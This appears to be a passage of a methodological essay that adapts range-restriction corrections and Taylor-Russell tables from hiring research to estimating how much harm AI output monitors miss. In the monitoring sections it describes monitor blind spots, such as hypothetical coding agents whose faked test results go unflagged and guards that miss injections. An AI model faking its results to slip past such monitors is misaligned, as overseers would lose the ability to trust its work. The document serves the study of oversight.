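For example, suppose a test has a validity of 0.50 and an employer hires the top half of applicants. Dunbar and Linn calculated that the standard deviation of scores would fall to 0.603 of its original value and the correlation to 0.33. U is 1 ÷ 0.603, or 1.66, and the formula corrects 0.33 back to 0.50. In their simulation of 5,000 people, the formula corrected 0.398 to 0.577, slightly below the true 0.60 because of chance variation in the sample.

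The employer can measure U because it tested everyone who applied, but it has no performance records below the cut-off, so it cannot check that the line stays straight there. Correcting for range restriction therefore requires the same kind of guess as extending a monitor's curve of harm to scores that nobody reviewed.

### Hiring on something else

Selection is indirect when the employer hired on something correlated with the test rather than on the test itself. Suppose an employer hires people by their scores on Test A and also gives them Test B, to see whether B would be a good replacement. Among all applicants, A has a validity of 0.50 and B of 0.45, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.50 with each other. Dunbar and Linn calculated what the employer would see among the people it hired:

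| Share of applicants hired | Apparent validity of Test A | Apparent validity of Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Test A is better than test B, but an employer that hired half its applicants or fewer would conclude that B was better. Hiring on A narrows the spread of A's scores more than B's, so it lowers A's observed validity more.

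Case 3 corrects for this. Call the test under study x, performance y, and the score that the employer hired on z. U is now the ratio of standard deviations for z, and each r is a correlation among the people hired:

corrected r_xy = [r_xy + r_xz × r_yz × (U² − 1)] ÷ √([1 + r_xz²(U² − 1)] × [1 + r_yz²(U² − 1)])

Suppose the employer hired the top 30% on Test A. Then U is 1.94, Test B's correlation with performance is 0.33, and A's is 0.29. The correlation between the two tests falls from 0.50 to about 0.285. Case 3 gives the correct value for Test B, 0.45. If the employer used Case 2 as though it had hired on B, it would get only 0.36. Hiring on A leaves the standard deviation of B's scores at 90% of its original value, so Case 2 makes only a small correction.

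The mistake matters less when the two scores are highly correlated. In another simulation by Dunbar and Linn, the test and the hiring score correlated at 0.90, and the test's true validity was 0.60. Its observed validity among the half selected was 0.414. Case 3 raised this to 0.590 and Case 2 to 0.540.

Case 3 requires a record of z. Many employers do not have one, because their managers hired people on an overall impression that nobody wrote down. In 2006, Hunter, Schmidt and Le proposed a method for this situation that psychologists call Case 4. It uses the fact that test scores partly reflect luck, such as a good guess or a bad night's sleep. A manager who hires on an impression cannot select for luck on a test that people have not yet taken. Hiring therefore narrows the spread of real ability more than the spread of scores.

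Suppose 80% of the variance in applicants' scores reflects real ability and 20% luck, and scores among the people hired have a standard deviation 0.70 times that of applicants. The variance among those hired is then 0.49 times the applicants'. Luck still contributes 0.20, which leaves 0.29 for ability, compared with 0.80 among applicants. The standard deviation of ability is therefore √(0.80 ÷ 0.29), or 1.66, times as large among applicants as among those hired, while the standard deviation of scores is only 1.43 times as large.

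If the observed correlation is 0.30, Case 4 first removes the effect of luck, which raises the correlation to 0.39. It then applies the Case 2 formula with U at 1.66, which gives 0.58. Because the employer has to use the real test, the last step restores the effect of luck, which lowers the correlation to 0.51. Applying Case 2 directly to the scores would give 0.41.

Case 4 does not need z, but it assumes that whatever the manager hired on is related to performance only through the ability that the test measures. A manager who also favored unusually hard-working applicants would violate this assumption.

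### Pilots admitted regardless of their scores

To check a correction, researchers need a group selected without regard to test scores. The US Army Air Forces created one in 1943. Applicants for aircrew training normally had to pass a Qualifying Examination, which rejected between a quarter and a half of them. Those who passed took a set of tests, and psychologists combined the results into a score from 1 to 9 for each job, called a stanine. Applicants with low stanines were also rejected.

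*The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) describes how the Air Forces waived these requirements for 1,311 volunteers. The volunteers had to be 18 to 27 years old, pass a physical examination and have no criminal record. They took the usual tests, but the Air Forces left the stanines off their service records so that the training schools would not know them. About 20% eventually graduated as pilots. The experiment's purposes included checking the assumptions behind the statistical corrections and producing results that would convince people who did not trust such calculations.

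Thorndike compared 1,036 of these men with the 136 among them who would have met the strict standards in force at the end of the war. The figures are correlations with passing or failing pilot training:

| Score | All 1,036 men | The 136 who would have qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
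| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Without the unscreened group, the Air Forces could have concluded that the stanine was hardly better than a test of arithmetic and that Complex Coordination was worthless. Case 2 would not have helped with Complex Coordination, because it cannot change the sign of a correlation. Case 3 can change the sign because it adds a term for the selection that took place.

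The 136 men had been selected on both a pilot stanine of at least 7 and a pass on the Qualifying Examination. The fall from 0.64 to 0.18 is therefore not the effect of selecting on the stanine alone, though psychologists often cite it that way, and Case 2 fits only approximately. The distribution of stanines that DuBois gives implies a U of about 2.9, which Case 2 uses to correct 0.18 to 0.47. This is much closer to 0.64 than the uncorrected figure, but still well below it.

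Chance could explain the shortfall. If Case 2 were exactly right, a validity of 0.64 would fall to about 0.27 among the men who qualified, and the observed 0.18 is only about one standard error below that. With 136 men, the 95% confidence interval around 0.18 runs from about 0.02 to 0.34, and correcting its endpoints with Case 2 gives a range of roughly 0.05 to 0.7. The result is therefore consistent with the formula, but data from the 136 men alone could not have ruled out that the stanine was almost useless.

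The way Thorndike measured the correlations may also have contributed. Training produced only a pass or a fail, so he used the biserial correlation, which estimates the correlation with an underlying level of skill. It assumes that skill is normally distributed, which cannot be true both before and after selection. In artificial data with a true validity of 0.50, Case 2 underestimated the validity, by 20% in the most extreme example.

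The same experiment includes a milder test with more men. About 58% of the group passed the Qualifying Examination, and among them the stanine's validity was 0.59. Selection was indirect because it used the examination, which had a correlation of about 0.66 with the stanine and a validity of about 0.50. If examination scores followed a normal distribution, the assumptions behind Case 3 imply that the stanine's validity would fall from 0.64 to about 0.56. This is close to the observed 0.59, so the assumptions worked reasonably well when the Air Forces removed fewer than half of the men.

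### When the assumptions fail

Greener and Osburn (1979), in *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range*, tested the correction for direct selection on data where they knew the unrestricted correlation. When that correlation was between 0.60 and 0.80, the corrected figure was always closer to it than the uncorrected one. Between 0.30 and 0.55, it was usually closer. Between 0.10 and 0.25, correcting did not improve accuracy. This limitation is serious because many selection methods have validities in the lower two ranges.

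They also found that the correction was very sensitive to moderate bends in the line but not to fairly large differences in scatter. A bend matters because the formula extends the slope among the people hired to everyone else. If performance levels off at high scores, that slope is too shallow and the corrected validity is too low; if the line gets steeper, the corrected validity is too high.

Uneven scatter can still distort the correction when selection is severe. If high scorers' performance varies less around the regression line than other people's, the test looks more precise among those hired than it really is, and the correction exaggerates this. Dunbar and Linn report that in a 1980 study by Greener and Osburn, such corrections were mostly too high when fewer than half of the people were selected.

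In his own simulations, Dunbar compared these problems with the error from using the wrong formula. He selected people on a third variable, then applied Case 2, which ignores that variable, and Case 3, which uses it. The table shows the average error, in Fisher's z units, when he selected the top 10%. For small and moderate correlations, Fisher's z is close to the correlation itself.

| Relation between test and performance | Error of Case 2 | Error of Case 3 |
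|---|---|---|
| Straight line, equal scatter | −0.148 | −0.006 |
| Line flattens at extreme scores | −0.190 | −0.124 |
| Less scatter at extreme scores | −0.107 | +0.043 |
| Both | −0.170 | −0.093 |

Case 3 was almost exactly right when its assumptions held, but nearly as inaccurate as Case 2 when the line flattened. Most of the errors were negative, and Dunbar and Linn concluded that in typical studies the corrected validity is more likely to be too low than too high. But when Booth-Kewley applied the corrections to records from seven Navy technical schools in 1985, many of the results were too high. The reason may have been the unusual distribution of the performance measure, which was the number of days a student took to finish the course.

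Even an unbiased correction becomes less precise as selection becomes stricter. Suppose a study of 100 people produces a corrected validity of 0.50. The standard error would be 0.075 if the applicants' scores were no more spread out than those of the people hired, 0.135 if they were twice as spread out, and 0.198 if they were three times as spread out. In the last case, the employer would have to study about 328 more people to make the corrected figure as precise as the uncorrected one.

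Thorndike also pointed out that selection can change what the measure of performance means, a problem that no formula addresses. As the Air Forces admitted only more capable men, the flying schools were still under pressure to fail the usual proportion. Thorndike suspected that they increasingly failed men for reasons other than how well they flew. If so, graduation became a poorer measure of flying ability, and correcting a correlation with graduation for range restriction does not account for that change.

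### The dispute over how much restriction to assume

All these corrections require knowing how much selection narrowed the spread of scores. Psychologists often lack this information when they carry out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They have usually taken the average restriction from the studies that reported it and applied it to all the others.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that this had made many selection methods look better than they are. They explained the argument for practitioners in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The argument depends on the difference between predictive studies, where researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired, and concurrent studies, where they test people who already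 have the job. Only predictive studies normally show how widely applicants' scores varied, but about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent.

Employees in a concurrent study almost never got their jobs through the test under study. Any restriction is therefore indirect, and Sackett and colleagues argued that it is usually small. Applying the large corrections from predictive studies to concurrent ones would then overestimate validity. Sackett and colleagues did not object to the formulas, but they recommended making no correction without a sound basis for estimating how much restriction occurred.

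The revisions were substantial. The table compares them with a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter that other researchers had cited more than 6,500 times:

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical questionnaires scored by what predicts performance | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
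| General mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the changes come from newer data rather than from the dispute about range restriction. By 2023, Sackett and colleagues had lowered the validity estimate for mental ability tests again, to 0.23. The revisions make less difference to employers that combine several methods. Across all combinations of five common methods, average validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

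How small the range restriction is in concurrent studies depends on how closely the original hiring decisions matched the test scores. Suppose an employer hired the 30% of applicants a manager rated highest. If those ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired would be about 90% of that among all applicants. It would be about 80% with a correlation of 0.7, and 64% with 0.9.

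Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argued in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that a correlation as high as 0.9 is not implausible and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. In a separate commentary, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) objected to a single rule for all selection methods. They cited research in which the standard deviation among employees averaged about 70% of applicants' for mental ability tests but over 90% for personality measures.

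They also saw no good evidence that concurrent studies suffer less restriction than predictive ones. A 1984 meta-analysis had found roughly equal uncorrected validities in both kinds of study. This evidence is relevant but not decisive, because applicants may try harder than employees or give more flattering answers about themselves, which could make the validities similar even if the amounts of restriction differ.

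Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that Oh and his co-authors had read their advice too broadly. They supported correcting a concurrent study when the needed information about applicants was available. Their concern was with meta-analyses, where the original studies often do not say how employees were hired. They accepted that severe restriction can occur in the situations Oh and colleagues described, but considered those situations uncommon. They argued that omitting the correction would usually make the validity estimate only slightly too low.

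A small change in the spread of scores is not enough to establish this last point, as Test B shows. Hiring the top 30% on Test A left B's standard deviation at 90% of its original value, yet B's correlation with performance fell from 0.45 to 0.33. The fall was large because Test A was a good predictor of performance. A weaker hiring method lowers the correlation less. Suppose a manager's judgement correlates 0.2 with performance and 0.3 with a test whose true validity is 0.30. If the employer hires the half of applicants the manager rates highest, the test's apparent validity falls only to 0.27. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how well the original hiring methods predicted performance, which most of the studies do not report.

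Oh and colleagues raised another objection, that Sackett's team had underestimated the restriction because they used Case 4. In the same example, if luck accounts for 20% of the variance in Test B's scores, Case 4 gives B a validity of about 0.37, but the true figure is 0.45. This estimate is too low because Test A predicts performance partly through abilities that B does not measure, which violates an assumption of Case 4.

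One option is to estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national data. In 1994, Sackett and Ostgaard found that the standard deviation among applicants for a particular job was on average 10% smaller than in the whole workforce. To estimate the spread among applicants, Oh, Mendoza and Le recommended using national figures with a reduction of this kind, which they considered better than assuming no restriction. Sackett and colleagues were more sceptical of national figures but allowed that figures for a specific occupation might be acceptable.

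Analysts with identical records of the people hired can report very different correlations, depending on how they correct for range restriction. In the earlier illustration of Case 4, an analyst who made no correction would report the observed correlation of 0.30, one who assumed direct selection with a ratio of 0.70 would report 0.41, and one who used Case 4 with the same ratio would report 0.51.

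Researchers can make a direct comparison when they can study unselected applicants. Fine (2025), in *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing*, used the same assessment and performance measure for existing consumers and for applicants at two large financial institutions. The validities did not differ significantly, and correcting the figures for existing consumers would probably have made them too high. This supports Sackett's side, but the study covered only one assessment, and the people were consumers rather than employees.

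Many employers now use several hurdles in turn, as the Air Forces did and as AI monitoring pipelines do. According to Oh, Mendoza and Le, the traditional corrections do not directly apply to this kind of selection. These corrections assume that an employer combines everything it knows about an applicant into one score, so that a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. With successive hurdles, an applicant who fails the first is rejected, however well they would have done on the rest.

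## Applying the range restriction correction to a monitor

An AI monitor that scores outputs has much in common with a hiring test. The company has a score for every output, as an employer has a test score for every applicant, but reviewers judge only the outputs that the monitor flagged:

| Hiring | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Output |
| Test score | Suspicion score |
| Hiring the applicant | Flagging the output |
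| Job performance | Severity of harm, as a reviewer judges it |
| Validity | Correlation between suspicion score and severity |

If the monitor flags every output above a cut-off on its own score, selection is direct, and the company can use Case 2 to estimate the correlation between score and severity among all outputs. Estimating the miss rate from that correlation takes a second step with further assumptions. No published study appears to have tested either step on an AI monitor, so the case for using them rests on their record in hiring and on whether monitors meet the assumptions.

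### From a correlation to recall

Suppose the suspicion scores in the running example follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Stage one flags the top 1%, which are the outputs that score more than 2.33 standard deviations above average. The standard deviation of scores among these flags is 0.311 times that among all outputs, so U is 1 ÷ 0.311, or about 3.2. Reviewers grade the severity of 200 randomly chosen flags, and the grades have a correlation of 0.20 with the scores. Case 2 gives:

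corrected r = 0.20 × 3.2 ÷ √(1 + 0.20² × (3.2² − 1)) ≈ 0.55

The psychologists Taylor and Russell worked out the second step in 1939 to tell employers what share of their hires would succeed. They assumed that test scores and performance are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that performance scatters normally, by the same amount at every score, around a straight line. Their tables give the share of hires who succeed, based on the test's validity, the share of applicants hired and the share of applicants who could do the job. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the example of a test with a validity of 0.35, used by an employer that hires the top 20% of applicants when half of all applicants could do the job. About 70% of the hires succeed, but the employer has hired only 28% of the applicants who could do the job.

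In monitoring terms, 70% is the precision, 28% is the recall, and the share of applicants who could do the job is the base rate. The tables take the base rate as given, but an AI company doesn't know it. The company does know its precision and the share of outputs it flags, and Case 2 supplies the correlation, so it can solve for the base rate instead. The software that Waller (2023) describes in *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors* does this: the user enters any three of the four quantities and it calculates the fourth. Recall follows directly:

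recall = precision × share flagged ÷ base rate

Suppose reviewers read all 10,000 flags and find that 10% are harmful, a much higher precision than in World A or World B. Suppose also that the correlation between score and severity among all outputs is 0.6. The flags average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on suspicion, so they average 0.6 × 2.67, or 1.60, on severity. Severity among the flags is close to normal, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The most severe tenth of the flags therefore starts at about 1.60 + 1.28 × 0.82, or 2.65, and this must be the level at which reviewers call an output harmful. In a normal distribution, 0.40% of all outputs lie above 2.65. Harmful flags make up 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.10%, of all outputs, so recall is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25%.

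The answer changes greatly with the correlation:

| Correlation among all outputs | Base rate | Harmful outputs per million | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.22% | 12,200 | 8% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 0.40% | 4,000 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.15% | 1,500 | 67% | 33% |

The monitor flags the same 1,000 harmful outputs in every row. Few other harmful outputs can have scored below the cut-off if its scores track severity closely, but the number rises as the correlation weakens. A correlation of 0.4 would be respectable for a hiring test, but a monitor with that correlation would miss more than nine in ten harmful outputs.

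Sampling error makes the estimate imprecise even if every assumption is true. With 200 graded flags, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.20 runs from about 0.06 to 0.33, and the Case 2 correction widens this to between 0.20 and 0.75. Even if the company knew that its precision was exactly 10%, its best estimate of recall would be 19%, but anything from 3% to 53% would be consistent with the data. Grading all 10,000 flags would narrow the recall range to between 15% and 23%.

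### When reviewers only answer yes or no

Case 2 was designed for graded outcomes such as job performance. Reviewers of AI outputs often decide only whether an output is harmful, and these yes-or-no verdicts correlate less strongly with the monitor's score than grades do. In the example, a correlation of 0.20 with graded severity would fall to about 0.14 with verdicts. If the company put 0.14 into Case 2, it would get a corrected correlation of 0.41 and estimate recall at 9%, less than half the correct figure of 19%.

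The biserial correlation, which Thorndike used for pilots who passed or failed, is meant to recover the correlation with the underlying grade. Here it overestimates it, turning 0.14 into 0.24, which Case 2 then raises to 0.62, for a recall of 28%. The formula assumes that average scores rise linearly with severity, but flagging has removed all the scores below the cut-off, and most of the remaining scores are just above it. The company can't calculate the tetrachoric correlation, which is for two yes-or-no variables, because it requires counts of harmful and harmless outputs among both flagged and unflagged outputs, and the company has those counts only for the flagged ones.

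A probit model suits the problem better. It assumes that the chance of harm rises with the score along an S-shaped curve:

chance that an output with score x is harmful = Φ(a + bx)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. When the monitor flags by score alone, the same curve applies to flagged and unflagged outputs, so the company can estimate a and b from its flagged outputs without Case 2. If all outputs' scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation with latent severity (the hidden grade behind the verdict) is b ÷ √(1 + b²), and the base rate is Φ(a ÷ √(1 + b²)). In the example, a is about −3.06 and b is about 0.66, which gives a correlation of 0.55, a base rate of 0.53% and the correct recall of 19%.

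But the company would need far more than 200 verdicts to find those values. About 20 of the 200 would be harmful, and the 95% confidence interval for the latent correlation would run from roughly zero to 0.8. Recall could then be anywhere from 1%, the same as flagging outputs at random, to about two thirds.

Personnel researchers have tested corrections for yes-or-no outcomes only under much milder conditions. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, noted that earlier methods required the user to know the base rate. Their method fits a probit-like curve to data from the people selected and uses it to draw plausible outcomes for everyone else. It does this 20 times and averages the results to estimate both the base rate and the correlation.

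They tested the method on simulated groups of 500 applicants, with base rates from 10% to 90%. The average errors were small when the employer selected 20% or more of the applicants. When the employer selected 10% directly on the test score, the method underestimated the correlation by about 0.1 and overestimated the base rate by about 7 percentage points. Both errors would make a monitor's recall look worse than it is. At 10% selection, Case 2 underestimated the correlation by only about 0.05, but it was less precise overall.

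Pfaffel and colleagues urged caution when more than 70% of outcomes are missing. A monitor that flags 1% of outputs leaves at least 99% missing. Pfaffel and colleagues also excluded any simulated group with fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures among those selected. In World A, 200 randomly chosen flags would include one harmful output on average, so they would have excluded nearly every such sample.

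### Stored scores and the shape of their distribution

The company can measure U only if it keeps the scores of unflagged outputs. Pfaffel and colleagues recommended that employers store rejected applicants' scores for the same reason. Storing a number for each output takes little space, and it also lets the company check whether its scores are normally distributed.

The correction needs scores that vary among the flagged outputs, and many monitors' scores probably don't. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two kinds of guards, which are classifiers that screen a model's responses. One gave its verdict immediately, and its scores were spread out and fairly well calibrated, meaning they matched how often it was right. The other reasoned in writing first, and 99.8% of its scores were either zero or one. When almost all flagged outputs have the same score, the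 scores hardly vary enough to correlate with severity.

Language models that grade text on a numerical scale similarly tend to give many texts the same score. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a model using a five-point scale gave the top mark in 78.9% of its evaluations. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of them. To flag the top 1% of outputs by such scores, a company would need another way to choose among ties.

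Rescaling the scores to fit a bell curve is easy unless there are many ties, but the result of Case 2 depends heavily on the scale. Suppose the company records each output's percentile, so that scores run evenly from 0 to 100. The top 1% then spans one hundredth of the full range, so U is 100 rather than 3.2, and Case 2 would turn an observed correlation of 0.10 into more than 0.99. If scores instead followed an exponential distribution, which has a much longer upper tail than the bell curve, the flagged outputs' scores would be as spread out as those of all outputs. U would then be 1, and Case 2 would leave the correlation unchanged.

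All three scales can rank the outputs in the same order. Case 2 still gives different answers on them because it assumes a linear relationship between score and severity, which generally cannot hold on more than one scale.

The correction also depends on the shape of the severity distribution. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, as in World A, the normal model places the threshold for harm 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. Few datasets are large enough to show whether a normal distribution is accurate that far from the mean.

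Some evidence on score distributions comes from computer vision. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, fitted curves to the scores that classifiers gave to positive and negative examples, such as images with and without pedestrians. Across 78 groups of scores, a truncated normal curve was among the three best fits in 48, and a gamma curve, which can be lopsided, in 53. At least one of the two was always in the top three. But each dataset had only about 800 to 2,000 items, too few to learn anything about events as rare as one in 10,000.

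They also used the curves to estimate recall. Their method combines the scores of all items with a few labels, and in one case 20 labels were enough to come very close to the true precision and recall. In another, the assumed curves fitted badly and the estimate was biased, but with 100 labels it was still far better than an estimate from those labels alone. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) extends the approach to several classifiers at once. In tests that included content moderation, the extended method reduced error by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labelled data alone.

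These results are encouraging for using stored scores, but Welinder and colleagues chose the items to label at random from the whole dataset. A company that reviews only flagged outputs has no labels below its cut-off, so it could not tell if a curve fitted badly there.

### Harm that receives ordinary scores

Counting harmful flags cannot distinguish World A from World C, because there are 50 in each. The normal model appears to manage it.

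Under that model, stage-one recall of 50% in World A requires a correlation of about 0.59 between score and latent severity, and recall of 5% in World C requires about 0.21. Harmful flags would score further above the cut-off with the stronger correlation, averaging 2.98 standard deviations above the mean in World A and 2.74 in World C, compared with 2.67 for all flags. With 50 harmful flags, the company could usually tell these averages apart.

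World C could also arise if a monitor for coding agents is good at detecting stolen passwords but does not detect faked test results. World C has the same 100 harmful outputs as World A, all involving passwords, and 900 more in which an agent faked its results. The monitor gives these 900 average scores and flags none of them. The 50 harmful flags are identical to those in World A, with the same average score of 2.98. The company would apply the correction and estimate stage-one recall at 50%, ten times the true figure. Reading more flags would make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

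The estimate is not much better if the monitor flags a few of the faked results. If their scores were distributed like those of harmless outputs, the monitor would flag about 1% of them, or nine. The company would then find 59 harmful outputs among the flags, with an average score of about 2.93. The normal model would give a stage-one recall of about 41%, while true recall would be 59 out of 1,000, or 5.9%. The nine extra flags give reviewers a chance to notice that faked results exist, but the correction treats all 59 as members of a single group.

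Real monitors vary in how well they catch different kinds of harm. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. It wrongly blocked a similar share of harmless cases in both tests, 9% and 10%. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of safety classifiers and also found large differences between categories of harm.

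A monitor's flags can all come from one kind of failure. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders over several messages for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check decides whether each test conversation passes. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it flagged 121, all because the agent had failed to reply. Someone who studied only those 121 would have learned nothing about the agent's other errors, such as losing track of the customer's basket.

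Faulty design partly explains this. A language model also assessed the conversations and often described the defects in its notes, but the check that decided the outcome did not use those assessments. No correction based on the flags could have revealed the fault, whatever its cause.

A company can reduce the problem by estimating a separate correlation for each kind of harm. This would help if reviewers found both stolen passwords and faked results among the flagged outputs, but it can't help with a kind of harm that never appears there.

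### Several stages and keyword filters

The calculation so far uses stage one's precision. If the company instead combined stage one's 1% flag rate with the 20% precision of the outputs stage two forwards, it would conclude that stage one had flagged 2,000 harmful outputs. The true number is 50 in World A and 100 in World B.

Case 2 also fails when a company flags outputs on a combination of scores and wants to evaluate one of them. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulated a university that ranks 1,000 applicants by the sum of their entrance test score and school grades. The test's true validity was 0.60. When the university admitted the top 10%, Case 2 underestimated the validity by 0.14 on average. Case 3, which takes the combined score into account, underestimated it by only 0.02 on average. Single estimates from Case 3 were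 still unreliable, and 95% of them fell between 0.24 too low and 0.15 too high.

Selection in successive stages requires a different method. *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs* (Mendoza, Bard and colleagues, 2004) shows that when an employer selects first on one test and then on another, every correlation among the people hired is biased. The employer can still use data from the people hired to estimate, without this bias, how performance depends on both scores together. It can likewise use data from everyone who passed the first test to estimate how the second score depends on the first. With these two relationships, it can fill in the missing second scores and performance ratings and calculate the correlations for all applicants.

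An AI company could do the same with the scores from its two stages and the verdicts on the outputs that reached reviewers. Mendoza and colleagues assume that the tests and performance are jointly normal, and that every decision depended on recorded scores. The second assumption fails if, for example, a researcher reads the transcripts whose summaries look worrying and doesn't record that impression as a score. It also fails if the company changes a filter and doesn't record which version handled each output.

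To turn the corrected correlations into recall, the company would need a version of the Taylor–Russell calculation with more than one cut-off, such as the one Thomas, Owen and Gunst published in 1977. In their example, 60% of applicants could do the job, and the employer uses two tests that each have a validity of 0.70 and correlate 0.50 with each other. If the employer sets equal cut-offs so that 20% of applicants pass both tests, 97% of its hires succeed, but it hires only 32% of the suitable applicants. A two-stage monitor can likewise have nearly perfect precision and still miss most of the harm, even if both stages are quite accurate.

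A keyword filter ahead of the monitor causes a more basic problem. If a company sends its monitor only the outputs that contain certain words, the rest get no score, so the company cannot measure how widely scores would vary among all outputs. It also cannot use Case 3 with the keyword as the selection variable. Every output that passes the filter contains a keyword, so that variable is constant among the scored outputs and its correlation with other variables cannot be calculated.

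At best, the correction then describes the monitor's recall among outputs that contain a keyword. In Anthropic's search for security incidents, for example, a correction based on Claude's judgements could cover only the transcripts that had passed the initial scan for signs of internet access. Overall recall would also depend on how many relevant transcripts that scan had excluded, which can't be estimated from Claude's scores.

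### Where the correction can help

The correction is easiest to defend when it is used to compare monitors that companies have tested on differently filtered data. Suppose reviewers grade the top 20% of outputs from one monitor and find a correlation of 0.30 between score and severity. They grade only the top 1% from another monitor and find 0.20. If both sets of scores are normal, U is about 2.1 for the first monitor and 3.2 for the second. Case 2 then corrects the correlations to 0.56 and 0.55, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.20 comes almost entirely from the filtering.

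This comparison still requires that both monitors run on similar traffic with similar kinds of harm. If they run on the same outputs, there is little reason to use the correction, because reviewers can get the ratio of the monitors' recalls under much weaker assumptions by reviewing everything that either one flags.

The correction can also show what a company would have to believe for its recall to be acceptable. Under the normal model, with 1% of outputs flagged and a precision of 10%, recall exceeds 50% only if the correlation between score and latent severity is above about 0.74. The Air Forces' pilot stanine had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, so a company that said its monitor caught most harmful outputs would need evidence that the monitor predicts harm better than the stanine predicted success. The company should report recall across the whole range of plausible correlations,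 since a single corrected figure would hide how much the estimate depends on the correlation chosen.

Companies may choose the most flattering assumptions. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of research on American admissions tests, complained that the tests' publisher consistently favored corrections that raised validity over those that lowered it in its reports. It argued that range restriction corrections can't be trusted until their assumptions are tested. A monitoring company would face a similar temptation, because a larger correlation means a higher estimated recall.

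AI companies can test the assumptions more easily than most employers can, because they can read unflagged outputs, whereas an employer would have to hire rejected applicants to see how they performed. The correction can help a company decide how many unflagged outputs to read. If 1,000 of 10,000 flagged outputs are harmful, a correlation of 0.4 implies about 11 harmful outputs in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged ones. A correlation of 0.6 implies about three, and 0.8 implies about one for every two such samples. Finding 11 in one sample would therefore be strong evidence against a correlation of 0.8.

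Reviewers can also use the stored scores to choose which outputs to read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes using a model to help choose which content to sample on an online platform. If the correlation is 0.6, the normal model predicts that nearly 5% of the 10,000 outputs just below the cut-off are harmful, so reading 200 of them should turn up about nine. Finding none would be evidence against the normal model, but finding nine would support it only near the cut-off, because the faked test results in World C had average scores and would not be among the outputs read.

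## Selection models and varying thresholds

Range restriction corrections require a company to know what determined which outputs reviewers read, and often it has no record of this. Economists have a similar problem when they study women's wages, because they can see what working women earn but not what other women would have earned, and no survey records everything that led each woman to take a job or not. They use selection models to try to correct for these unrecorded reasons.

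### Heckman's two equations

The economist Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, used one equation for the outcome and another for whether anyone observes it. For a monitor whose reviewers grade severity, the equations would be:

severity = a + bx + u

tendency to be reviewed = c + dw + v

Here x and w are recorded features of an output, such as session length, and the same feature can appear in both equations. The errors u and v stand for everything the company did not record. Reviewers read an output if its tendency to be reviewed is above zero. In the standard version, u and v are jointly normal with correlation ρ and standard deviations σ and 1, respectively.

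If ρ is zero, the unrecorded reasons for review have nothing to do with severity, and an ordinary regression on the reviewed outputs gives the right answer. If ρ is positive, reviewed outputs are worse than their recorded features suggest. To find out by how much, start with v. Among reviewed outputs with a given w, its average is:

λ = φ(c + dw) ÷ Φ(c + dw)

φ is the height of the bell curve at that point and Φ is the share of the curve below it, which here equals the chance of review. Economists call λ the inverse Mills ratio. On average, u rises by ρσ for each unit of v, so:

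average severity of reviewed outputs = a + bx + ρσλ

The correction grows as the chance of review falls. The value of λ is 0.20 when that chance is 90%, 0.80 at 50%, 1.75 at 10% and 2.67 at 1%.

When a regression leaves out λ, its effect shows up in the coefficients of other variables. Suppose long and short sessions are equally severe on average, but reviewers read 10% of the long ones and 1% of the short ones. If ρ is 0.5 and σ is 1, the average severity of the short sessions they read is 1.33 above the average for all sessions, while that of the long ones is only 0.88 above it. Staff would wrongly conclude that short sessions are more dangerous. Heckman gives a similar example, in which having children appears to affect working women's wages only because it affects which women work.

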